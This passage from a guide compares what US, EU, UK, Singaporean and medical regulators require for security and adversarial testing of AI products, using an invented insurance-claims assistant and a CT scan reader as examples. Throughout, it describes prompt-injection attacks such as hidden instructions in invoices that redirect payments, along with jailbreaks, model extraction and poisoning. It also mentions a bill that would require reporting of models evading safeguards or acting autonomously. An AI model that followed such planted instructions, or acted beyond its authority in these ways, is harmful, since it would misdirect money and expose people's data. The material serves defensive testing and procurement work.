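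NIST's CAISI formed a partnership with GSA in March 2026 to evaluate AI for federal buyers. The agreement places no duty on vendors, but it gives GSA access to people who know how to measure agent hijacking. GSA will need that expertise if its automated assessments are to cover more than bias and truthfulness. None of the published accounts of the clause connects it to the partnership.

### What the agency could demand for the claims assistant

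Suppose the disaster-relief agency wants to buy the assistant this winter. The authority for each demand depends partly on whether it orders through GSA.

| Demand | Authority | Does the vendor have to agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Results from tests on realistic claims before launch | M-25-21, if the assistant is high-impact | The agency must test; the vendor's help depends on the contract |
| A report on ordinary penetration testing | FedRAMP's rules for the vendor's class of certification | Yes, as far as those rules require it |
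| Hidden instructions in invoices, with success rates and a retest | The agency's own contract, with M-25-21 as the reason | Only if the contract includes it |
| Advance notice of a new model, and 72-hour incident reports | GSAR 552.239-7001 | Yes, if the clause is in the contract |
| An automated assessment by the government | GSAR 552.239-7001 | Yes, if the clause is in the contract |
| Answers about red teaming for bias | M-26-04 | The agency may ask and may weigh the answer in choosing a vendor |
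| Controls from a NIST overlay | The agency's own contract | Only if the contract includes them |

Meeting the third demand would have revealed most of the serious faults in the assistant, but this demand has the least support in existing rules. The vendor may answer that FedRAMP has already approved the product. This is a valid point, because the FedRAMP Authorization Act of 2022 tells agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate, which Congress intended to keep them from repeating the same work. But the Act leaves each agency responsible for its own security and lets its head require more where there is a "demonstrable need".

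The agency can easily make that case because the assistant pays out money based on documents from strangers, and FedRAMP's older attack vectors don't require testing with a malicious invoice. The request should be limited to about two weeks of testing on the path from upload to payment, since a second full penetration test of the login page would repeat FedRAMP's work. If the vendor already has a recent report on that path, with the same model version and tools, the agency could accept it and pay only to test the attacks it leaves out.

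The price of a test depends partly on when the agency asks for it. Before award, the agency can put the test in the solicitation and compare several vendors' offers. After award, it is negotiating with one vendor, which can reasonably expect payment for any duty the original contract left out.

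## What the US defence department requires

Suppose the vendor adapts the claims assistant for military families whose furniture breaks when the armed forces move them to a new base. The product would probably face more test attacks before launch than it did at the disaster-relief agency, because the defence department runs its own tests on what it buys. The department can also write security duties into the contract, which may cover the vendor's computers, models and data as well as the product. The Trump administration has rebranded the department as the Department of War, so its documents use either name.

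### Four documents on testing

Two manuals bind the department's offices and the armed services: the Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026) and the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Two other documents give advice: the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), for government test teams, and its *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025), for the people who assess and approve systems. The tailoring guide also cites policy that binds those people. These documents bind a vendor only as far as its contract includes their terms.

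| Document | Force | Who tests | How it treats a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber manual (5000.103) | Binds the department | Vendor and government teams, during development and after changes | Like any other part of a system |
| Operational manual (5000.101) | Binds the department | The armed services' operational test agencies | Excludes it until test procedures mature |
| Guidebook on AI-enabled systems | Guidance | Government development testers | Leaves most of the subject to a later release |
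| AI tailoring guide | Guidance | Cybersecurity teams, who pass their evidence to the official who approves the system | Asks for separate security evidence |

### Cyber testing before and after acceptance

The Department of War's cyber manual took effect on February 25, 2026. It covers all the department's systems, including vendor-hosted software, and requires cyber testing before every decision to authorise a system.

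Work should start before the department asks for bids. A working group maps the ways into the product, then holds a kind of war game in which people playing attackers, designers and future users discuss which attacks would stop the system from doing its job. For an assistant that must pay families the right amount, a diverted payment would rank well above a defaced login page, so testers would try it first.

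The vendor then tests the product, using qualified people who are independent of its developers, while government staff at least observe. Before the department accepts the product, a government team runs its own tests and recommends accepting it or sending it back for repair. The programme manager, who runs the purchase, makes the decision.

Under the manual, a test plan also may not leave out a component because someone already knows it will fail. For example, if the vendor knows that the model sometimes copies hidden text into case summaries, the team must still test the model. Testing matters here because the fault looked harmless until a tester used it to cause a second payment.

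The manual contains little about attacks specific to AI. Its entry on AI lists poisoned training data or model parameters, altered analytics "and other attacks", and model extraction for planners to consider. A team could consider all of these without testing for prompt injection, for example by uploading an invoice that contains hidden instructions. A stronger reason to run such a test is the general rule that test plans must include every relevant technique that attackers use, according to public, commercial and government sources. OWASP has recorded real cases of prompt injection, though relatively few, so a tester could reasonably argue that the rule covers it.

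### What the vendor must open and deliver

The programme manager must put cyber testing requirements in the contract. According to the Department of War, these should give the government physical access to the contractor's facilities, its suppliers' and developers' working environments, and the cloud infrastructure. They should also let the government use the contractor's test labs and, where applicable, give it the source code or the right to reverse-engineer the software.

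The claims assistant's vendor can open its own offices and hand over its own code, but it can't promise a visit to its model provider's data centre. It should say so before it signs, because the contract should also make it responsible for repairs if the government rejects the system over an exploitable flaw. The vendor would then have to deal with a weakness in a model it can't change. It could still do so by setting limits in its own code, such as the rule that payments go only to accounts already on file.

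The vendor must also deliver design information, test plans, raw test data, reports and details of its supply chain. When it repairs a flaw that affects the mission, it must supply "test-based evidence" that the repair works. This is a higher standard than the signed statement that Scarfone and colleagues were willing to accept in 2008.

The manual's list of what a report should contain covers configuration well, including the versions tested and any difference from the planned set-up. It also includes the attack techniques, the evidence that they worked and the effect on the mission. It doesn't include the number of attempts, which the department should also ask for when the attack is on the model.

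Changes to the product lead to more testing. Under the manual, teams assess the risks from new software releases, new kinds of attack, changed components and suppliers' systems that connect to the product. The unannounced model update in April would fall into at least one of these categories, but the team would have to know about it first, so it would still need the vendor's log of model versions.

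### Operational tests and the missing language model

Cyber testing during development looks for weaknesses while engineers can still repair them fairly cheaply. Operational testing checks whether a system works for its real users in realistic conditions. Live-fire testing checks whether a system survives attack and, if it is a weapon, whether it does the intended damage. US law requires live-fire testing mainly for weapons and for the vehicles, ships and aircraft that carry people into combat.

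The Department of Defense's operational manual, in force since December 2024, contains the department's most explicit requirement to attack AI systems during testing. Live-fire tests of AI-enabled systems must include data poisoning, interrogation, evasion and extraction, along with other "counter-AI techniques". The manual is less strict about operational tests, in which testers may evaluate a model's performance under adversarial attack and can measure, for example, its robustness against adversarial inputs.

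The manual's glossary defines "extraction" as using AI to retrieve information from data, which isn't an attack on a model. But the cyber manual uses the term "model extraction attacks", which usually means stealing or copying the model. A test plan should state which of these the team will attempt.

The bigger problem for the claims assistant is that the manual, which contains the department's most detailed operational rules for AI, doesn't apply to generative AI or reinforcement learning. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. It therefore covers the small classifier that picks out suspicious photographs for the fraud team, but not the language model that reads invoices and requests payments, which is the part a thief would most likely attack.

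Developers use separate sets of data to train, adjust and measure a classifier. The rules require the operational testers to have another set, which shares no examples with those and which the developers never see. If the vendor trained its classifier on photographs of flooded houses, the testers might hold back 2,000 photographs of scratched tables and broken lamps, including some of staged damage. A classifier that had learned to recognise water stains would do badly on them. Showing the vendor the photographs the classifier got wrong would help the vendor fix it, but would make those photographs useless for the next independent test.

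The manual also directs programme managers and testers to obtain the vendor's training data, trained parameters, training methods and computing environment. The vendor can supply these for its own classifier, but it couldn't supply them for the hosted language model even if the manual applied, because the provider doesn't release the weights.

Two other rules in the manual would suit the whole assistant. Testers must evaluate a model together with the software and people around it, which is the only way to find a theft that combines a planted note with a faulty web page. They must also consider whether users notice and react to unexpected behaviour. A tired claims handler is therefore part of the system, and a test could include a few false requests to see whether she catches them. The department could put both rules in a contract for a generative product.

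### What the guidance adds

The Department of Defense's guidebook starts from the premise that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, so it focuses heavily on evidence other than test results and on getting that evidence into the contract.

For example, it recommends paying for instruments that record how a system reached its decisions. A system may pass a test for the wrong reason, as when the software drops hidden text before the model can read it, so testers can't assume the system will also pass with other invoices.

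Under the guidebook, the department can also invite bids with different levels of data access when vendors want to keep their data secret. For example, a vendor might offer one price with the classifier's training photographs and a lower one without them. The department could then compare the difference with the cost of the extra testing it would need without the photographs. Pricing secrecy in this way is more useful than arguing about whether the vendor is entitled to it.

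Under the Department of Defense's tailoring guide, the servers and software that host a model need an authorisation to operate. The model itself doesn't, but it needs its own security assessment, and the results go into the file for the whole system. The guide lists penetration testing among its priorities for both the hosting layer and the model during development. Its lists for deployment and monitoring include continuous monitoring and vulnerability scans, but not penetration testing. A programme that followed only these lists could penetration-test the assistant once and never again, but the cyber manual's rules on changes should prevent that.

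The guide takes its list of threats from MITRE ATLAS. Threats to systems in use include injection attacks, evasion, copying a model, working out what data it was trained on, and "cost harvesting", which is similar to running up the vendor's bill with very long documents. Officials choose which of the recommended controls suit their system. According to the guide, there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" on how much security evidence is enough, so two approving officials could reasonably ask the same vendor for different tests.

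The guide treats an existing FedRAMP approval as equivalent to the department's Impact Level 2, which is for public information. A cloud service that handles non-public information needs further controls specific to the department. Families' addresses and medical details are presumably non-public, so the vendor would need those controls in addition to the approval it obtained for the disaster-relief agency.

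According to the guide, adding a model to an approved system usually doesn't require a new authorisation, but the security team must check that the model doesn't introduce unacceptable risk. If the risk has changed, the system should get a new authorisation decision. The vendor's stored attacks would be good evidence here, as they were after the April update.

### The threats that Congress named

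Congress has been more specific about attacks on models than the department's manuals are. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets defence policy. In *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the U.S. Congress told the department to adopt a single cybersecurity policy for AI within 180 days. The policy must address these threats:

| Threat in section 1512 | What it could mean for the claims assistant |
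|---|---|
| Model serialisation attacks | Someone hides malicious code in a saved model file, and the code runs when the vendor loads the file |
| Model tampering | Someone alters the fraud classifier so that it passes a certain kind of photograph |
| Data leakage | One family receives another family's medical details |
| Adversarial prompt injection | Hidden text in an invoice redirects a payment |
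| Model extraction | A dishonest claimant copies the fraud classifier through repeated queries |
| Model jailbreaks | A claimant gets the assistant to promise a payment that the rules exclude |
| Supply chain attacks | Someone compromises a software component that the vendor uses |

Prompt injection and jailbreaks are the important additions, because the operational manual excludes generative AI and the cyber manual's entry on AI doesn't name either attack. The policy must also include standards for governance, testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation". Congress left the content of those standards to the department. The section doesn't specify who should test, how many attempts to make or how often to repeat them.

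The policy was due by June 16, 2026. The department also had to review its AI security practices and report to the armed services committees by August 31. The report had to identify gaps in protection and assess the risk from unauthorised AI software, including models from foreign countries of concern. Both dates have passed, so a vendor preparing a bid should ask the contracting officer whether the policy is in force and which tests it requires for the purchase. The section binds the department, so a vendor doesn't breach it by failing to test for prompt injection.

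### Section 1513 and the contractor's own security

The same law also covers the companies that make and host the product. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the department to develop a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must address tampering, theft, poisoned data, counterfeit parts and insider threats, as well as monitoring and incident reporting. The strictest requirements are for the most capable systems, with protection similar to that of national security systems.

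The section defines the protected technology broadly, including source code, model weights, training data and software for evaluating whether a model is trustworthy. The vendor's stored set of past attacks might count as that software. It deserves protection either way, because anyone who stole it would learn which attacks the vendor tests for and could try others.

The department must require companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under its contracts to follow the framework, either by amending the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its own contracting rules, or by similar means. The definition covers companies that have an agreement with the department, so a model provider that only supplies the contracted vendor may fall outside it unless the new rules include a flow-down clause.

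Congress also told the department to weigh the benefits of these rules against how much they would slow down AI, and to tailor them to each company's work. The claims assistant's vendor, which hosts a small classifier, should therefore face lighter duties than a company that trains the most advanced models. The section doesn't require a penetration test or red-team report from either company, though the framework could add one.

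Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026), a law firm's reading of section 1513, points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework or for the contractors' duties. It requires only a status update to Congress by June 16, 2026. The firm compares this with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which began in the defence act for 2020 and wasn't final until autumn 2025. A vendor should look for a DFARS clause in its solicitation before accepting a customer's claim that "section 1513 requires" something.

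### What the CMMC suspension changes

Under Section 1513, the framework should extend existing schemes, including CMMC, as far as feasible. CMMC checks how contractors protect certain kinds of sensitive government information on their own systems. A CMMC assessment could show that the vendor controls who can log in to the server holding families' files, but it doesn't test whether text in an invoice can make the assistant pay a stranger.

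CMMC's second phase, which would have brought in outside assessors, was due to start on November 10 (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). The department suspended the phase in July and set up a task force to review the whole programme. Industry submitted more than 1,100 responses, running to over 10,000 pages (Harper, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, 2026). According to the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, more than half of the respondents favoured the pause.

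The main argument for the suspension is cost, which Davies said was hitting small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". She also objected that an assessment shows a company's security only at one moment. The assessors asked in reply how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. A certificate based on a single assessment is weak evidence about a product whose model can change quickly, but without outside assessors the department depends more on what contractors say about themselves.

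During the suspension, contractors still have to meet the existing NIST standard for protecting sensitive information, SP 800-171. Harper reports that the department expects to enforce it through self-assessments and some government-led assessments.

The suspension doesn't cancel section 1513 either. The department can still write AI duties into DFARS without waiting for CMMC, because the law requires it to build on existing schemes only where feasible. But the plan to add AI checks to a working system of outside assessors now depends on what the task force decides. Continuous monitoring might suit AI better than periodic certificates, if the department makes that change. It would still need to include test attacks on the product, because monitoring a vendor's servers wouldn't show that a new model had become easier to fool.

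### "Unbiased AI" terms and a pending bill

In October 2026 the department issued contract guidance that carries out M-26-04, the White House memorandum on bias in language models. MeriTalk reports that the guidance contains standard wording for solicitations and contracts, which officials may adapt to each purchase. Officials may ask vendors about model training, evaluations, content moderation and other safeguards. If the department notifies a contractor in writing that an output appears to break the principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, the contractor has 15 business days to respond.

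The guidance is about bias rather than security, but adversarial testing could help a vendor answer such a notice. If a claimant posts a screenshot of the assistant making a partisan remark about military families, the vendor needs to know whether the assistant said this unprompted or after prolonged coaxing. A vendor that keeps full logs and has already tested how easily people can provoke such remarks can give an informed answer within the deadline. The department may still object to the output, since showing that a jailbreak caused the remark doesn't show that the safeguard was adequate.

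Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed a bill that would go much further for the largest suppliers. The Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 would apply to companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to other conditions (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to report who can access their model weights, any past evasion of safeguards and any "unprompted autonomous actions" by their models. They would also have to confirm at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate.

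Under the bill, a company would have 72 hours to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a vulnerability after learning that it was material. A serious red-team finding could therefore start the seven-day deadline even if no attacker had exploited the flaw. The claims assistant's vendor is probably too small for the bill to cover, but the bill might cover its model provider. Four companies signed defence contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each. If the bill became law, the department might learn of a flaw in the assistant's model before the vendor did, so the vendor would need its own agreement with the provider to receive the same warning.

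## What financial regulators require

The insurer in the example has its own supervisor, which will hold it responsible for what the claims assistant does. If the assistant shows one claimant's medical report to another, the insurer can't escape responsibility by blaming the vendor that built it. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's banks and insurers, stated this principle in October 2026. Financial firms "remain accountable for AI used in the services they deliver", including AI that other companies develop or run, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*.

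Without this principle, a firm could escape a duty by outsourcing the work. Supervisors usually have no direct power over a small software vendor, so the insurer has to obtain by contract whatever its supervisor may ask for, such as test reports, access for testers and notice of changes. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is a partial exception because it lets European authorities oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical, though the claims assistant's vendor is unlikely to be one of them.

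### Security testing and model validation

Banks and large insurers have two established ways of checking an AI-enabled product, usually handled by different departments. Security testers check whether someone can break into the system. Model validators check whether the model's method suits its purpose, its data are adequate and its predictions match what happens later. Model validation developed around the formulas that banks use to price loans and estimate losses.

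A validator reviewing the vendor's fraud classifier would compare the photographs the classifier flagged with the claims that investigators later confirmed as fraudulent, and would ask how the vendor chose the training photographs. A security tester would instead try to steal or alter the classifier's file.

Neither the validator nor the security tester would necessarily try the repairer's invoice, with its hidden instructions. The validator would probably draw her test invoices from past claims, few of which contain such instructions. The security tester might see only a logged-in claimant using the upload page as intended. The attack concerns them both, because the model mishandles a document and a thief gets money as a result. Most financial rules come from either model validation or security testing, so they tend to cover this attack only in general terms.

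### Yearly tests under DORA

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025, and its testing rules follow the security tradition. At least once a year, all but the smallest firms must test the systems that support their critical or important functions, which for an insurer presumably include paying claims. The testers must be independent but can be the firm's own staff.

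DORA requires firms to choose appropriate tests and lists examples, including vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, end-to-end tests and penetration tests. It doesn't name prompt injection or any other attack on a model. An insurer could therefore commission a scan and an ordinary penetration test of the claims assistant and say it had complied. But it would have some trouble defending that choice if it knew that the model reads strangers' documents and requests payments.

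### A threat-led test of the claims assistant

Some firms must also undergo a threat-led penetration test, a supervised attack on live systems based on intelligence about the firm's likely attackers. DORA requires firms that the authorities designate to run one at least every three years, though an authority can change the interval. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules, which follow an older European framework called TIBER-EU. Authorities can excuse even a large insurer if its technology risks and its importance to the financial sector don't justify a test.

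Suppose the insurer has a designated subsidiary in the EU. A small control team there chooses which functions to test, including claims payments. Almost nobody else knows about the test, because staff who expect an attack are more alert than usual. The control team can include someone from the vendor, but the vendor's other security staff should not know, because the test also measures their response.

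An outside intelligence company then spends about four weeks studying who might attack the subsidiary and how. Prompt injection is most likely to enter the test at this stage, because the testers have a good reason to try it if the company reports that criminals are hiding instructions in invoices. If the company reports only phishing and stolen passwords, the testers could spend the whole test on those.

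The testers attack the live systems for at least 12 weeks. If they get stuck and the authority agrees, the control team can give them a "leg-up", meaning information or access that lets them continue. Afterwards the testers and defenders replay the attack together and discuss what else could have happened.

DORA requires contracts for services that support a critical or important function to oblige the vendor to take part in these tests and cooperate fully. The vendor would need a similar promise from its model provider, and should get it long before any test, because keeping the test secret conflicts with the provider's terms. If nobody at the provider knows about the test, its abuse team might suspend the account and stop real claims. If the provider refuses permission, the control team could give the testers a leg-up by letting them bypass the model and send a forged payment request to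 the vendor's code.

A live test also puts real claimants at risk. The European Commission warns that such tests can crash systems or cause the loss, alteration or disclosure of data. If testers plant a note in a real case summary, it could mislead a claims handler months later, so they should run the attack on an invented claim in the live system.

Secrecy also makes this kind of test poor at measuring success rates, because the testers can't upload thousands of invoices without someone noticing. If a hidden instruction works 3% of the time and they upload only 30 invoices, there is a 40% chance that every one fails. The subsidiary could then receive a clean result on an attack that would eventually work for a repairer who kept trying. These tests are also three years apart, while the product's model might change every few months, so the yearly tests have to supply most of the evidence about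 the model.

DORA sets rules on testers' independence and experience. A firm may use its own staff for some tests but must hire external testers for one test in every three, and a team that mixes the two counts as internal. An insurer tested every three years could therefore go about nine years between fully external tests. The largest banks must always use external testers, and every firm must use an outside intelligence company. The European Commission cautions firms to check that testers can imitate a targeted attack on a whole organisation, because ordinary penetration tests often examine a single system.

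BAUER GROUP's *RTS (EU) 2025/1190*, a supplier's compliance notes, estimates that a test typically takes nine to 14 months and costs €150,000 to €500,000. This is only one company's estimate, but it suggests why a vendor with six designated customers would want to avoid six tests. DORA sometimes allows a pooled test, in which several financial firms test a shared supplier together and one of them handles the paperwork.

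### CBEST in the UK

The Bank of England launched CBEST in 2014, before TIBER-EU existed. Like TIBER-EU, it uses intelligence about real attackers to plan attacks on a firm's live systems. Accredited companies supply the intelligence and carry out the attacks.

The main difference is that DORA sets the duty to test and the usual interval in law, while under CBEST, a supervisory programme, the regulators select the firms and agree the timing with them. A British insurer that isn't selected can use STAR-FS, a similar scheme with less involvement from the regulators.

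CBEST also bases the choice of attacks on threat intelligence, so it allows prompt injection tests but doesn't require them. Like its EU counterpart, the UK insurer needs the vendor's agreement before testers can touch systems the vendor owns. A CBEST report could be valuable to the insurer's directors but of little use to the vendor's other customers, because it contains sensitive details of the insurer's defences and mostly concerns its people and networks.

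### New York's Part 500

New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks, insurers and other financial companies licensed in the state. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires a qualified internal or external tester to penetration-test each company's information systems at least once a year, from both inside and outside the systems' boundaries. Companies must also scan for vulnerabilities and fix them promptly, prioritizing by risk. The smallest companies are exempt.

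Part 500 doesn't mention attacks on AI. A tester could satisfy its wording by attacking the login page from the internet and then trying an employee's account, without uploading a malicious invoice. It may be unclear whether a vendor-hosted product counts as one of the insurer's own systems. But a separate part of the regulation requires companies to set minimum security practices for suppliers and assess them periodically. Either way, the vendor can expect a request for its latest penetration test report.

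In October 2024 the department sent companies a letter about AI and cybersecurity. The department said the letter imposed no new requirements and explained how companies could use Part 500 to address AI risks. Much of the letter is about criminals who use AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice on the phone. It also discusses companies' dependence on suppliers and the large amounts of data that AI products collect.

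The closest it comes to discussing an attack on an AI product is its advice to consider monitoring for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract confidential information. Monitoring would help against a claimant who keeps asking the assistant about her neighbour's file, but not much against the repairer, who never sends a query.

### What replaced SR 11-7

For 15 years, the main US guidance on model validation was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. It asked banks to check a model's design, monitor it in use and compare its results with actual outcomes. For suppliers, it often meant a request for documents about how their models worked.

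The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on April 17, 2026 with joint guidance, which the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, according to its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2.

The new guidance does not cover language models. The agencies' reason, quoted in the American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, is that generative and agentic AI are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. If a large bank bought a version of the claims assistant to handle disputed card payments, the guidance would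 cover the classifier that looks for doctored receipts but not the language model that reads customers' letters and requests refunds. The US defence department's manual on operational testing makes a similar division between the two.

The exclusion is reasonable in some respects. Validators can check a loan model against actual defaults, but a case summary has no single correct wording to compare it with. Detailed guidance on language models might also go out of date within a year. However, banks most need guidance on the products that change fastest and can act by themselves. The consultancy Protiviti describes the omission as intentional and notes that the agencies promised a request for information on AI models. On July 9, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described that request as planned. Such a request only gathers comments and may not lead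 to new guidance.

The exclusion applies to one guidance document, and the bank's duties on information security and outsourcing continue, so a vendor would be wrong to tell the bank that its language model is exempt from scrutiny. The bank also faces financial risk. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew 978% between 2021 and 2025, while standard insurance policies left large gaps. The starting number was probably small, but a bank's lawyers are unlikely to ignore the increase.

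### A framework and a questionnaire in the US

The US Treasury has backed a broader, voluntary document, the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which adapts NIST's general AI framework to banks and other financial firms. The Cyber Risk Institute, an industry body, helped develop it with more than 100 financial institutions. Cooley's *US Treasury Releases New AI Risk Management Resources for Financial Institutions* describes the framework's questionnaire, which identifies a firm's stage of AI adoption, and its matrix of 230 control objectives, arranged by stage.

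The Treasury framework covers testing under broad headings. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* lists subjects including validation, monitoring and third-party risk, and reports that many controls call for evidence that would withstand an audit. Neither law firm's summary mentions red teaming or prompt injection. A bank that wants the invoice attack tested should quote the control objective it relies on, and a vendor should ask the bank for one. The framework is voluntary, so the claim that it requires a red team is doubtful.

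American insurers answer mainly to state regulators, who coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). Roughly half the states have adopted its model bulletin on AI, according to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*. The bulletin discusses testing, due diligence on vendors and rights to audit them, as the trade site Coverager explains.

The NAIC has also been developing the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a set of questions for examiners that was formerly called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. Twelve states began piloting it in March 2026. Fenwick's *NAIC Expands AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot Program to 12 States* describes its four exhibits, which cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, details of high-risk systems, and data. All four are optional for examiners. Version 7.0 was due to go forward for adoption at the NAIC's November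 14–17 meeting, according to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026).

This version pairs questions with requests for documents, so that examiners can check an insurer's account of its testing. Under its guidance on human review, examiners should consider whether the reviewer can actually reverse a decision, has the right experience, and sometimes does overrule the product. If claims handlers approved all 3,000 of the assistant's recommendations last quarter, an examiner might reasonably question whether they had read them. The insurer could answer better with results from a test that included a few false requests.

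Summaries of the supplement refer to testing in general and do not single out attacks on AI. But Mondaq's *NAIC Summer Meeting Sharpens Focus On AI, Data, And Technology Governance* reports that a presentation at the NAIC's August meeting listed five things to consider about an AI product's risk. One was how quickly vendor updates can change the product's behaviour, which is close to the problem of silent model updates. Another was whether an insurer that depends on a supplier can test, challenge and override the product.

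### Singapore's guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its final guidelines on AI risk on October 7, 2026, covering all financial firms and all kinds of AI. They are broader than the American model-risk guidance because they include generative AI and agents. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*, firms should meet the expectations on oversight and risk assessment from October 7, 2027, and those on controls and staff capability by October 7, 2028. MAS guidelines aren't law, but MAS can consider a firm's compliance when assessing its risk.

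The controls include testing, cybersecurity, human oversight, monitoring and change management, in proportion to the risk. The Straits Times reports that a basic policy is enough for proofreading emails, while AI used for lending or underwriting needs much stricter controls. An assistant that decides claims seems closer to underwriting. If an insurer can't reduce the risk from a supplier's AI to a level it accepts, MAS expects it to consider limiting, suspending or replacing the service. MAS plans to consult again in 2027 on whether firms need more guidance on agents.

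The November 2025 draft listed prompt injection and data poisoning among the risks of generative AI, according to Techgoondu's *Singapore proposes AI oversight, risk management guidelines for financial sector* (2025). Press accounts of the final guidelines describe the controls in more general terms, so an insurer should check the final wording before citing the guidelines as a reason to test for either attack.

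| Rule | Force | Tradition | Attacks on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, yearly tests | EU law | Security | General wording: "appropriate" tests |
| DORA, threat-led tests | EU law, for designated firms | Security | Covered if the threat intelligence points to them |
| CBEST | UK supervisory programme | Security | Covered if the threat intelligence points to them |
| New York Part 500 | State regulation | Security | General wording: yearly penetration tests |
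| New York's 2024 letter | Guidance | Security | Advises monitoring for queries that extract data |
| SR 26-2 | Guidance, mainly for large US banks | Validation | Leaves out generative and agentic AI altogether |
| Treasury-backed framework | Voluntary | Both | General headings, in law firms' summaries |
| NAIC supplement | Optional questions for examiners | Mainly governance and validation | General questions about testing, in law firms' summaries |
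| MAS guidelines | Guidelines, from October 2027 | Both | Draft named prompt injection and data poisoning |

### Which team in a bank owns the test

None of these rules specifies which department should red-team a bank's language models. In many banks it will probably be the security team, which already hires testers, writes rules of engagement and has a yearly testing deadline under DORA or Part 500. American model validators have a weaker case for running these tests now that their main guidance excludes generative AI.

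The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has treated adversarial testing of AI partly as a job for model validators. Its 2024 review of banks, *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management*, has a chapter on validation and others on generative and third-party AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted MAS artificial intelligence model risk management observations for financial institutions* summarises the review's testing points, which include adversarial simulations, stress tests and fairness checks. The review also suggests extra testing to compensate for what a bank can't see in a supplier's AI. Verdantix's *Singapore authorities consider stepping up AI risk oversight in the financial industry* anticipated tension between banks' risk and technology chiefs over the approach in MAS's 2025 draft.

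Each team is likely to miss something if it works alone. Security testers may stop after one malicious letter produces a refund, because one success proves the weakness, but that would leave them without a success rate to compare with the next version's. Validators would want several hundred attempts and a check on the automated judge, but they might test the model by itself and never learn that the code blocks refunds to unfamiliar accounts.

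A sensible division of the work would make one person responsible for the whole test. Security testers could design the attacks and run them through the real product, and validators could set the sample size and check the scoring.

The vendor can often tell how a bank has arranged this from the bank's requests. If security asks only for a penetration test report and model risk asks only for accuracy figures, probably nobody at the bank is responsible for testing the malicious letter. The vendor should raise it with both teams before signing the contract. Otherwise each team may assume that the other has tested for it, and the bank may learn only after a theft that neither did.

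## What health regulators and EU product law require

If AI-enabled software counts as a medical device, a regulator usually reviews the manufacturer's security evidence before the product goes on sale. This gives hospitals an advantage over banks as buyers of AI-enabled software.

The claims assistant isn't a medical device, so this section uses a second invented product, a scan reader that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. When it finds signs of a bleed, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's list. The manufacturer trained the model in-house on labelled scans. Nobody types instructions to it, so an attacker has to alter the scan.

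Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) device rules. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists the conditions for this exemption, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. The scan reader is therefore subject to the FDA's device rules.

### What section 524B requires

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) interprets the ability to connect broadly, so a USB port is enough, even if the manufacturer never intended the device to go online.

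The duties apply when a manufacturer asks FDA for permission to sell a cyber device or submits a modified version for review. It must provide:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including how it will disclose them
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure
- updates on a regular cycle that it can justify, and as soon as possible for critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks
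- a list of the device's software components, including commercial and open-source ones

FDA recommends penetration testing in the guidance, but the law doesn't mention it. The guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may show that its device is secure in another way, though a reviewer will probably ask why there is no test report.

The current edition dates from February 2026. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, FDA revised it partly to match a new regulation on manufacturers' quality systems.

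### The penetration test report

FDA wants the penetration test report to cover the testers' independence and expertise, and the scope, duration, methods, and results of the testing. Testers may work for the manufacturer, but the report should explain how separate they are from the developers. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report, which makes it harder to leave out unfavorable findings.

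The manufacturer adds its own assessment of the findings, with reasons for any it decides not to fix. If it postpones a fix, it should say when it will release the fix and whether devices sold in the meantime will get it. FDA also recommends testing after release at intervals that suit the risk, for example once a year.

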